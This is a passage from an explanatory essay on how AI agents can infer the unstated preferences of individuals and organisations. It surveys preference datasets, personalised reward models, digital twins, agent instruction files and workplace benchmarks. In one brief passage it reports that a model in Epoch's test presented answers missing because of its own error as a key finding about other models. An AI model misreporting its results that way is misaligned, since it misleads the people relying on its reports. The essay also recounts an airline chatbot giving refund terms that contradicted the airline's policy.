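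Offering different candidates fixed the problem, which collecting more votes on the same narrow choices would not have done. But different candidates help only if someone, or some model, thinks of the missing option. A request for diverse values might produce lunches from four cuisines and still leave out the question about allergies. Letting people say what is wrong with all the options therefore also helps. The researchers later used their method to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, and people explained their choices in 44% of them.

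### Answers without a settled view

Even with good options to choose from, a person may have no opinion. Some people answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same survey questions at different times were often only weakly related.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether people's answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. Some answers are non-attitudes, given by people who have no real opinion on the question. Others are preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question emphasizes. For example, a treatment sounds better when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate.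 People may also interpret the same question differently, with one person taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean comforting.

Non-attitudes can make a group appear to agree or disagree. Suppose a survey asks 100 managers whether visitors should get cloth or paper napkins, and 80 of them have never thought about it. If those 80 tick the first option, cloth, and the other 20 split evenly, cloth wins by 90 to 10. That looks like a shared assumption, but the managers who have a view are evenly divided. If the 80 instead choose at random and the other 20 all want cloth, the result is about 60 to 40, which looks like a dispute even though everyone with a view agrees.

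Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two public datasets where people had rated responses or requests on 100-point scales. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases where someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, and most of the rest as mistakes in doing the task.

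PluriHarms asked people to rate how harmful requests were and compared their ratings within three pairs of requests that meant the same thing but used different words. The same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and the reworded version 0. With only three pairs, these results show that wording can matter a great deal, but not how often it does.

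Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters also scored harm about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so selecting consistent raters may partly select people with extreme views. The paper leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

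Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and the kind of content. The findings may not fully apply to reward models, however, since both datasets contain scores and reward models usually learn from choices between two responses. A person could score an answer 60 one day and 80 the next but still prefer it to the same alternative both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such choices, especially between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, probably reflect stable preferences.

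Collecting more answers of the same kind would average out random choices, but it wouldn't correct for a habit of ticking the first option. Developers would learn more by repeating some questions, changing their wording and order, and letting people say they have no preference. Repeating questions won't reveal that two people understand "helpful" differently, because each may apply their own meaning consistently. To find that out, developers would have to ask people what they took the question to mean. If a manager has no view about napkins, no data can reveal one, though she may form one when she sees them on the table.

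### Local habits that look universal

Training data can also make an assumption look more widely shared than it is. HH, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues compare, is an older public collection in which 115 people made 169,352 comparisons, nearly 1,500 each, all in English. If most of those people thought sandwiches were a suitable lunch for visitors, a reward model trained on their choices would have a lot of evidence for that assumption, but almost none about whether anyone else shared it.

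Writing has the same effect, because people seldom mention that their customs are local. Someone in London who describes a meeting over sandwiches is unlikely to add that hosts elsewhere might be embarrassed to serve them. Because writers leave out what seems obvious to them, some shared assumptions are missing from the text and some local ones look shared.

The 21 models' lean towards secular and self-expressive values is recent evidence of such a skew. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival-oriented answers. An office manager in Delhi might therefore get different defaults from her agent in English and in Hindi, even if she wanted the same thing. Models from many developers leaned the same way while people in every country surveyed were divided, so agreement among models is poor evidence of agreement among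 people. The study doesn't establish how much of the skew comes from the training text, the people who rated the models' answers or the developers' own choices.

More data from the same writers and raters would only make a model more confident in their habits. Data from other countries and in other languages would help, as long as developers record where each judgment came from. If they pool the data without that record, a model may learn that raters choose sandwiches for lunch in 60% of comparisons instead of 80%, but not that the choice depends on where people are eating.

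## Guessing one person's assumptions from population patterns

Linked data show which judgments came from the same person, and therefore which tastes go together. Managers who pick the cheaper of two suppliers may also tend to skip dessert and order exactly enough food. If a few patterns like this account for most of the differences between people, an agent doesn't have to learn each of a new manager's assumptions separately. A few answers would show roughly how closely she fits each pattern, and the agent could guess the rest from the choices of similar managers. Film recommendation sites have long worked this way.

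### Shared dimensions and personal weights

Several research groups have built reward models on this idea. Such a model scores each response on a few dimensions, together called a basis, that are the same for all users. Each user has her own weight for each dimension, and her reward for a response is the weighted sum of its scores, so the same response can have different rewards for different users.

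Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each weight into a part common to the whole population and a personal deviation. With *K* dimensions, user *u*'s reward for response *y* is

$$r_u(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\bar{w}_k + \delta_{u,k}\right)\phi_k(y)$$

where φₖ(y) is the response's score on dimension *k*, w̄ₖ is the population's weight for that dimension, and δᵤ,ₖ is how far this user's weight departs from it.

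Suppose lunches differ in only two ways, how cheap they are and how smart they look. Ham sandwiches score 3 for cheapness and 1 for looks, and a hot buffet scores 1 and 3. If the population's weights are 0.5 for cheapness and 0.7 for looks, the reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 for the sandwiches and 2.6 for the buffet. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means the buffet should win about 60% of comparisons. A manager who deviates from the population's weights by +0.4 and −0.4 has weights of 0.9 and 0.3. Her rewards are 3.0 for the sandwiches and 1.8 for the buffet, so she should pick the buffet only 23% of the time.

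An agent that had never met this manager would have to work out her weights from her choices. If she picks the sandwiches over the buffet, she probably gives cheapness more weight than looks. If she also picks them over a platter that scores 2 and 3, she probably gives cheapness more than twice as much weight. People are not perfectly consistent, so each choice only makes some weights more likely than others. But it also helps the agent predict what she would choose among lunches she has never seen, because they are scored on the same two dimensions.

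Training adjusts the dimensions and each person's weights together until they fit the recorded choices, so developers don't have to name the dimensions. For each new user, developers keep the dimensions fixed and fit only that user's weights, which takes far less data.

### Predictions from a handful of answers

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind, PReF, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, it beat a single shared reward model by 10–15% on AUC, a standard measure of how well scores separate preferred responses from rejected ones. PReF chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about the user's weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

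Nearly all of these users were simulated. In one dataset, language models played 84 users, each with two traits, such as a preference for short answers. The other dataset was PRISM, the collection of chatbot conversations with real people. The method requires users to judge the same responses, which PRISM's participants had not done, so the researchers used language models to supply the missing judgments. Using more than about six dimensions helped little on PRISM. This fits the hope that people differ in only a few ways, but it could also mean that simulated users are simpler than real people.

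In PReF's one test with real people, 28 volunteers each answered 15 questions, then compared GPT-4o's usual answers with versions tailored to them. They preferred the tailored version 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. This is encouraging, especially since the dimensions came from simulated users and the reward model, based on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, was small. But the tailored answers were compared only with untailored ones, so they could have won because of changes most people like, rather than anything specific to each volunteer. Comparing them with answers tailored to another volunteer would have ruled this out.

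Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested much the same design with Google's Gemma 1.1 2B. Their simulated users each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten answers from a new user, the model predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten answers in a prompt, did no better than chance. The test suited the method because each simulated user judged a text by adding up its properties, and few real people choose answers based on properties like the number of adverbs.

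Barreto and colleagues also took an ordinary reward model, trained without regard to who had made each judgment, and fitted personal weights to the features it had already learned. The personal weights brought no improvement. Features that predict the average person's choices may leave out what people disagree about, in which case no set of weights can recover it.

Their mathematical analysis also suggests that a budget for collecting judgments is better spent on more raters than on more questions per rater. With a fixed group of raters, some error in predicting new people remains however many questions each rater answers, whereas adding raters keeps reducing it. For a fixed number of judgments, their limit on this error is lowest when each judgment comes from a different rater, although they accept that recruiting so many people may not be practical.

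### A formatting fault that looked like personalisation

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested a method, also called LoRe, on real people's judgments. The method learned shared dimensions of preference from 643 PRISM users, then predicted the choices of another 643. With about four examples from each new user, it was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a single reward model shared by all users.

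When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code that Bose and colleagues had published, they found a fault in how it prepared the data. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could pick the preferred response by choosing the one without brackets, even in the test data, which had the same fault. Removing the fault lowered accuracy on unseen pairs from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the off-the-shelf reward model that LoRe started from.

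Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second error, which made the code use an unrelated part of the network instead of the reward model's scoring layer. They report that LoRe's creators, in private correspondence, attributed the higher published accuracies to the formatting problem. So the ten-point gain on PRISM is not good evidence that four answers are enough to tell which population patterns fit a new person.

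### Personal weights that add nothing

Eldagla and colleagues then used their method to test how much personal weights help with real people. They studied 1,029 PRISM users and 200 users from the English part of Community Alignment, the dataset whose creators deliberately varied the responses on offer. All their models started from the internal representations of an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

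Because the method separates the population's weights from personal deviations, the researchers could set every deviation to zero and measure the effect. On Community Alignment, accuracy on unseen pairs changed by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted her choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's did. The typical Community Alignment user had judged 225 pairs, and personal weights did not improve predictions even for users who had judged at least 250.

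However, the population's weights predicted choices on Community Alignment about three points better than the off-the-shelf reward model, and they did almost as well for people who had contributed no training data.

For 60 such people, the researchers also fitted personal weights from a few answers:

| Answers from the new user | Accuracy with population weights | Accuracy with personal weights added |
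|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The 1.2-point loss after five answers is about as large as its margin of error, so it may be due to chance. But nothing in the table suggests a gain. With so few answers, the personal weights probably fitted each user's passing choices as if they were lasting tastes.

A method that finds no personal differences may simply be bad at finding them. Eldagla and colleagues checked for this by creating artificial users with known, conflicting tastes. For these users, a user's own weights did better than another user's by 40 points on average. The researchers also planted an artificial preference in PRISM's real data, which split the users into two camps with opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, though each user still had only about 15 judgments. The method can therefore recover large,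 simple differences.

PRISM's users may still want different things. Eldagla and colleagues point out that real differences may be weaker than the planted ones, or take a form the method cannot represent. The formula gives each person the same weights for every occasion. A manager who wants cheap food for routine visits and upscale food for clients would end up with weights in between, which might predict neither choice well.

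The starting model may also be part of the problem. The Skywork model learned from pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues got no benefit from personal weights on features learned that way. The planted preferences do not settle this, because the researchers defined them using the same representations that the method reads. A reward model trained from the beginning to tell people apart might do better on the same data. Results from two datasets and one starting model cast doubt on claims of personalisation from five answers, but they do not show that it is impossible.

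### What five hundred answers reveal

Another approach skips the weights and gives a language model everything known about a person, with an instruction to answer as she would. Researchers call the result a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin one American's answers to over 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and what they would pay for various products. That is far more information than any office agent is likely to have. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and put the same questions to the twins.

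They scored accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a miss by one point scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers, which shows whether people whose twins scored higher on an outcome also tended to score higher themselves.

| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
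|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full set of answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. It did more for the correlation, although 0.197 is still low. (The correlation for a model that knew nothing is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.)

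Personal data can improve an agent's correlation score without improving its accuracy. Suppose two managers of the same age, income and education have lunch limits of eight and twelve dollars a head. Using only their demographics, an agent guesses ten dollars for both and is wrong by two dollars each time. With more data, it guesses ten for the first and fourteen for the second. It now ranks the managers correctly and the correlation is perfect, but each guess is still wrong by two dollars, and the agent would now overspend for both. Peng and colleagues found a similar result for a question about feeling a lack of control. Full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

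A company that ranks customers by their likely interest in a product may need only the order. A ranking is of little use to an agent with one principal, because the agent needs this manager's spending limit, not whether she is thriftier than someone else.

The twins stayed close to the typical answer, and their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the answers of a twin with a person's full data were closer to those of a twin with only the person's demographics than to the person's own. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

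Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original survey. GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off had the best overall results, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

Part of the problem is the personal data. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' answers to the original 500 questions and to each new one. Unlike the twins, this model could learn directly how the old answers related to the new ones, but the correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers still stayed below 0.29. Over two hours of questionnaires apparently captured little of what determined these people's answers to new questions.

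### Better results from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) got more encouraging results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. A language model then predicted survey answers it had not seen. The 2024 version of the study used GPT-4o, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, but the researchers have since run it with Claude Opus 5.5.

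| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were almost no more accurate than guessing the most common answer. An agent that guesses a manager's views from her age, sex and politics would do about as well by assuming she gives the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of demographic predictions and the consistency of people's own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on building twins from existing survey panels, quotes an earlier round of results in which the combined data reached 86% of people's own consistency. The new figures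 work out to 92%, and the newer model may account for some of the improvement.

Population patterns helped most when they covered the same questions the model had to answer. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. It predicted new people's answers correctly 75.2% of the time, up from 69.0% without this training. When they trained the same model on demographics instead, it reached only 62.2%. The first result shows the hopeful idea working roughly as intended, with rich information about one person and a record of how similar people answered. To do the same for the lunch order, a developer would first need to ask many managers what they mean by "cheap" and then know a good deal about each of them.

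The two twin studies probably differ mainly in how closely the new questions related to the old data. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but someone who has talked for two hours about her family, faith and politics has still said a lot that helps predict her answers to a survey of social attitudes. Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar articles, jobs and products. The studies also scored accuracy differently, one by exact matches and the other by distance from the actual answer, so their headline figures are not comparable.

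Even in the interview study, personal data did not help predict what people did with money. Participants played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys combined, compared with 0.21 for people's own choices two weeks later. The simulated players were also more rational than the real ones. Sharing with a stranger is not much like making an ordinary purchase, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that can predict a manager's opinions can also predict her spending.

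Park and colleagues' work also gives a reason to be wary of tests on simulated users, which include most of PReF's tests. When a language model simulated people from their demographics alone, the simulated attitudes varied along too few dimensions. Giving the model interview and survey data reduced this distortion but did not remove it. A method that assumes people differ in only a few ways will look better on these simulated users than on real people.

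### Which earlier answers matter

A later paper, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), looks for better ways to use the same 500 answers as Peng and colleagues. It argues that working out which earlier answers are relevant to a new question is a bigger obstacle than the amount of information. For example, a manager's answers about religion may help predict what she will serve but not how much she will pay.

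Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, tested a simple version of this with gpt-5.4-nano and gpt-5.4-mini. They had a model rewrite each of 100 people's survey answers as a three-part profile covering the person's background, way of making decisions, and values and priorities. The profiles raised accuracy over the raw answers by about 1.2 percentage points, mostly through gains on questions about prices. Adding the part on values and priorities, which recorded things like budgets, attitudes to risk and what the person had previously been willing to pay, improved accuracy on those questions by 3.4 points with one model and 2.6 with the other. The part on decision-making made no clear difference to them. The added text also made the profiles longer, so the comparison does not isolate what kind of information helped. Still, it suggests that a record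 of what a manager has paid for lunch before is more useful to an agent than an account of her personality.

A model can predict personality scores with a low average error without personalising, by giving everyone roughly average scores, since most people are near the middle. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's scores on a personality questionnaire from text those people had written. In many of the setups tested, the models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. Testing whether an agent has understood an unusual manager therefore requires looking at its errors for unusual managers, not its average error.

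### People who do not fit the pattern

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, measured what happens to such people. They used GPT-5 to create 1,000 imaginary users with long histories of conversation with a chatbot. The users seldom stated their preferences outright. One might ask for help with an email that mentioned what she liked to eat. Some preferences fitted the stereotype of someone with the user's background, some went against it, and some were neutral. Models had to answer a new request in a way that suited the user, either by writing an answer or by choosing among four reasonable ones.

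The researchers tested six OpenAI models: o4-mini, two versions of GPT-4.1 and three of GPT-5. On average, the models were right 48.9% of the time when the preference was stereotypical, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. Random guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The conversations contained evidence of the preference in every case, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models relied on population patterns instead of what the user had revealed.

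Some gap of this kind is unavoidable, even for an agent that reasons perfectly. Suppose 80% of managers at law firms want a formal lunch for visitors. One manager mentions in an email how much she enjoyed a taco truck, and managers who prefer informal lunches are three times as likely to make such a remark. The odds that she wants a formal lunch fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, or 57%, so formal is still the better guess. A second, independent remark of the same kind would bring the odds to 4 to 9, and the agent should switch to an informal lunch. If she does prefer informal lunches, the agent needs two remarks to guess correctly, whereas it needs none for a manager with the typical preference.

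The study doesn't show how much of the gap is avoidable, because its users are imaginary and their mix of preferences reflects the researchers' design rather than how common each preference is. Other results suggest that the models reason poorly about individuals. They did no better when the researchers removed long stretches of irrelevant conversation, so finding the evidence was probably not the main problem. They also scored only 17.5% when they had to recognise that a preference in the conversation belonged to someone other than the user. If the manager once pasted in a colleague's request for oysters, the agent might conclude that the manager likes oysters.

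Training reduced the problem. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a small model, Qwen3-4B, to infer preferences from conversations. Its overall score on the multiple-choice questions rose to 53.8%, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. Another version, which read the history in pieces and kept only a short written summary of the user, scored 55.2%. Because the summary is in plain English, the manager could read it and delete the line that says she likes oysters.

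## Rules and habits known only inside an organisation

An agent that has read years of a manager's conversations may know her tastes well and still order from a caterer her firm hasn't approved, because the firm sets the list of suppliers and even she may not know what is on it.

An organisation's assumptions are harder for an AI to learn than a large culture's and, in some ways, harder than an individual's. Millions of people belong to a large culture and many of them write about it in public, so pretraining text contains plenty of evidence about what its members expect. A firm with forty employees leaves hardly any such evidence, and it may deliberately keep its spending limits private. An individual's assumptions can be private too, but she can answer questions about many of them. In a firm, there may be no one person who can do so, because the finance department knows the spending limit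 and only the receptionist knows which caterers can find the loading bay. The rules also change, and if a firm drops a supplier after a model is trained, the training data won't include the change.

A model can learn in training that firms often have approved suppliers, spending limits and rules about gifts to clients, so an agent can know what to look for. But it can't learn from other firms which suppliers a particular firm has approved.

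### Local knowledge and tacit knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek described part of this problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central planning. He argued that nobody has all the facts needed to decide how a society should use its resources. Different people hold different pieces, and much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half empty. Hayek argued that such knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and the right decision may depend on those details.

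Aggregate data lose a firm's circumstances in much the same way. A developer who pooled lunch orders from ten thousand offices could work out what offices typically spend per head, but not that one firm's lift will be out of order on Thursday. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot, who know such things. An AI agent won't know about the lift until someone tells it, though that takes only a sentence.

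Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands, but they usually can't say how. *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a new, imported machine for blowing light bulbs that Polanyi had seen in Hungary. For a whole year it failed to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. The Hungarians lacked a skill that nobody had managed to put into words.

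A manager may likewise see at a glance that a menu is wrong for a particular client without being able to state a rule. Hayek's argument explains why pooled data leave out much of what people in a firm know, and Polanyi's explains why they may be unable to supply some of it when asked.

A model can still learn tacit knowledge, which people can't state, if it gets enough examples. Software recognises faces very well after training on huge numbers of photographs, though nobody wrote out the rules. But a firm may have only thirty past lunches as examples, so assumptions that are both tacit and local are probably the hardest for an agent to learn.

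### An airline's refund rule

Even a rule that a firm has published can differ from what a sensible outsider would expect. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's reply, which offered reduced fares and said that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the lower rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights at the ordinary price. The reply had included a link to another page of the website, where the bereavement policy excluded requests made after travel was complete.

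Moffatt applied for the reduction within a week, and the airline refused. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He therefore held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

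The case shows that an answer can sound reasonable and still contradict the firm's own rule. An airline could well let grieving relatives fly first and send the paperwork afterwards, so someone who knew only about airlines in general would have had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, so the decision does not establish how it produced the answer. The case is not evidence that a language model filled a gap with what airlines usually do.

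Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot. An agent that found two conflicting refund policies in a firm's files would face the same difficulty, because both might be reasonable and only the firm can say which is in force.

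### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software teams already write down their rules for coding agents in a file kept with the project's code. The agent reads this file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, before starting work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects that have one.

*Agent READMEs* (2025) sorted the contents of such files into 16 categories. Instructions about testing, implementation details and architecture were the most common, while only 14.8% of files covered security, 14.5% performance and 8.7% the design of the user interface. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025), an earlier study of files for the agent Claude Code, found that commands for building and running the software came up most often, and that half the files gave an overview of the system. Teams seem to write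 mostly about how to operate the project, and less about what would make them reject work. They presumably care about security, but may think they don't need to mention it.

The files also need upkeep. *Agent READMEs* found that developers had changed between 59% and 67% of them more than once. Badly written files can do harm. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) cites research that found that agent instruction files commonly have structural mistakes and have introduced security risks.

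Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether the files improve results. They took 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. Four coding agents attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated itself. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by 2 points, but each difference could easily be due to chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

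Agents with a file explored and tested more, and costs rose by over 20% on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developers' file raised the cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out that the study doesn't show which instructions were worth the added cost.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on whether the code was correct. The study covered 288 runs by Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks, enough to rule out an effect larger than about 10 to 15 points. Khatri found that the agents failed mostly because they lacked skill, for example in designing a feature or connecting it correctly to the rest of the code, and a file of facts about the project would not have helped with that.

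These results are weak evidence about whether the files get agents to respect a team's own standards, because both studies counted a task as done when the code passed tests, and code that ignored the project's conventions could still pass. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task as a detailed specification and used tests meant to accept any solution that met it. These choices made the comparison fairer but removed much of the need for an instruction file.

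The agents did follow the instructions in the files. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the files are useful for specifying unusual practices, but that project overviews do not help. They recommend including only what the agent needs and can't find in the project's ordinary documentation. An office manager who applied this to standing instructions would leave out the description of the office and mention that couriers must use the back entrance.

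### Work that passes the tests and fails the review

In August 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with human review. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but METR judged none of it ready to accept as it stood. Common faults included too few new tests, missing documentation and formatting that broke the project's rules. The figures are out of date because much better models have since appeared, but tests of what code does still can't establish whether a project's maintainers would accept it.

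Missing documentation is a fault in almost any project, but the right formatting depends on the project. One way to tell general standards of quality from an organisation's own is to ask whether a competent person from a similar organisation would find the same fault.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own work, so the graders know the standards. In October 2026 six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each had its own workspace, about the same context as a new employee and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at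 real work?*). In November Epoch published results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Many of the failures that Epoch describes had little to do with not knowing Epoch's own rules and habits. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, which any research group would have rejected. Any research group would also have objected to most of the weaknesses that Epoch found in November, when models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

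A chart from the October round is a better example of missing a house standard. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still crammed too much information into its graph, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Designers elsewhere might also dislike the clutter, but how much to put in a chart is partly a matter of house taste. The examples gave the model information about that taste, but it failed to work out the standard from them. Hong and colleagues say that models generally did worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work. As Polanyi's work on tacit knowledge suggests, even a designer who knows the style may be unable to give much more than examples.

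Models can meet some of Epoch's standards. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Because the overall scores combine both kinds of failure, they can't show how much better a model would do if it knew Epoch's standards. Epoch could estimate this by having outside researchers grade the same work without seeing its house rules. If the outsiders accepted a piece that the staff rejected, the staff's reasons would be good evidence of standards that only Epoch holds. If both groups rejected it, a longer briefing on Epoch would probably not have made it acceptable.

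### Giving the agent the firm's files

If a model doesn't know a firm's rules because they were not in its training data, the firm can let the agent read its documents, email and chat. The agent would then have far more information than a single instruction provides, and it could look up the supplier list as any employee would.

The objection is largely right for rules that somebody has written down, though the agent still has to find them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark from office projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and other files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Anthropic has since released stronger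 models, and some of the failures probably happened because the models did the work badly rather than because they couldn't find the information.

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, gives more direct evidence about search. Its 480 tasks are set in simulated workplaces that contain all the files needed, according to TechInformed. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, still named "tracking down information across multiple domains" as the biggest cause of failure. This difficulty should shrink as models improve, because the files already contain the information.

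Better search will not always reveal which rule is current. The agent might find a supplier list from January and a message from March that reads "let's stop using them", but not who "them" refers to or whether anyone agreed. A firm may also have good reasons to deny an agent access to some messages, such as those about salaries or an employee's illness, and a rule about catering could appear in one of them.

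Some rules appear only in what people have done. Suppose three caterers, including the deli, deliver to the building, and none of the manager's last five orders went to the deli. If the manager had chosen among the three at random, this would happen about 13% of the time, since (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13, so the agent should not read much into it. Over 20 orders, random choice would produce the same pattern only about three times in 10,000. The agent could then be confident that the manager had a reason for not using the deli, but it would not know the reason. The firm might have banned the deli after a case of food poisoning, or the manager might just reorder whatever worked last time. In the first case the agent must avoid the deli, and in the second it could save money by using it. Another 20 orders from the other two caterers would fit both explanations equally well.

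Past spending is similarly ambiguous. If every lunch on record cost less than twelve dollars a head, the manager may have a twelve-dollar limit, or she may never have had a reason to spend more. The orders show what she accepted but seldom what she rejected. A message rejecting a quote of fourteen dollars a head would be more informative about her limit than a dozen receipts.

Other rules exist only in people's heads. The head of the firm may have fallen out with the owner of a café, and the receptionist may know never to order from it, though neither has written this down. Receipts won't reveal the rule either if the firm had other reasons not to order there. Like an AI agent, a new human assistant wouldn't know to avoid the café, but might overhear the story at lunch or notice the receptionist's expression when someone mentioned the place. Recording every office conversation would give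 an agent some of the same chances to learn the rule, but few employees would accept the loss of privacy. Otherwise someone at the firm has to mention the quarrel, much as a party to a contract often has to disclose special circumstances before it can hold the other side responsible for the losses they cause.

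## When to assume, when to ask and when the principal must say

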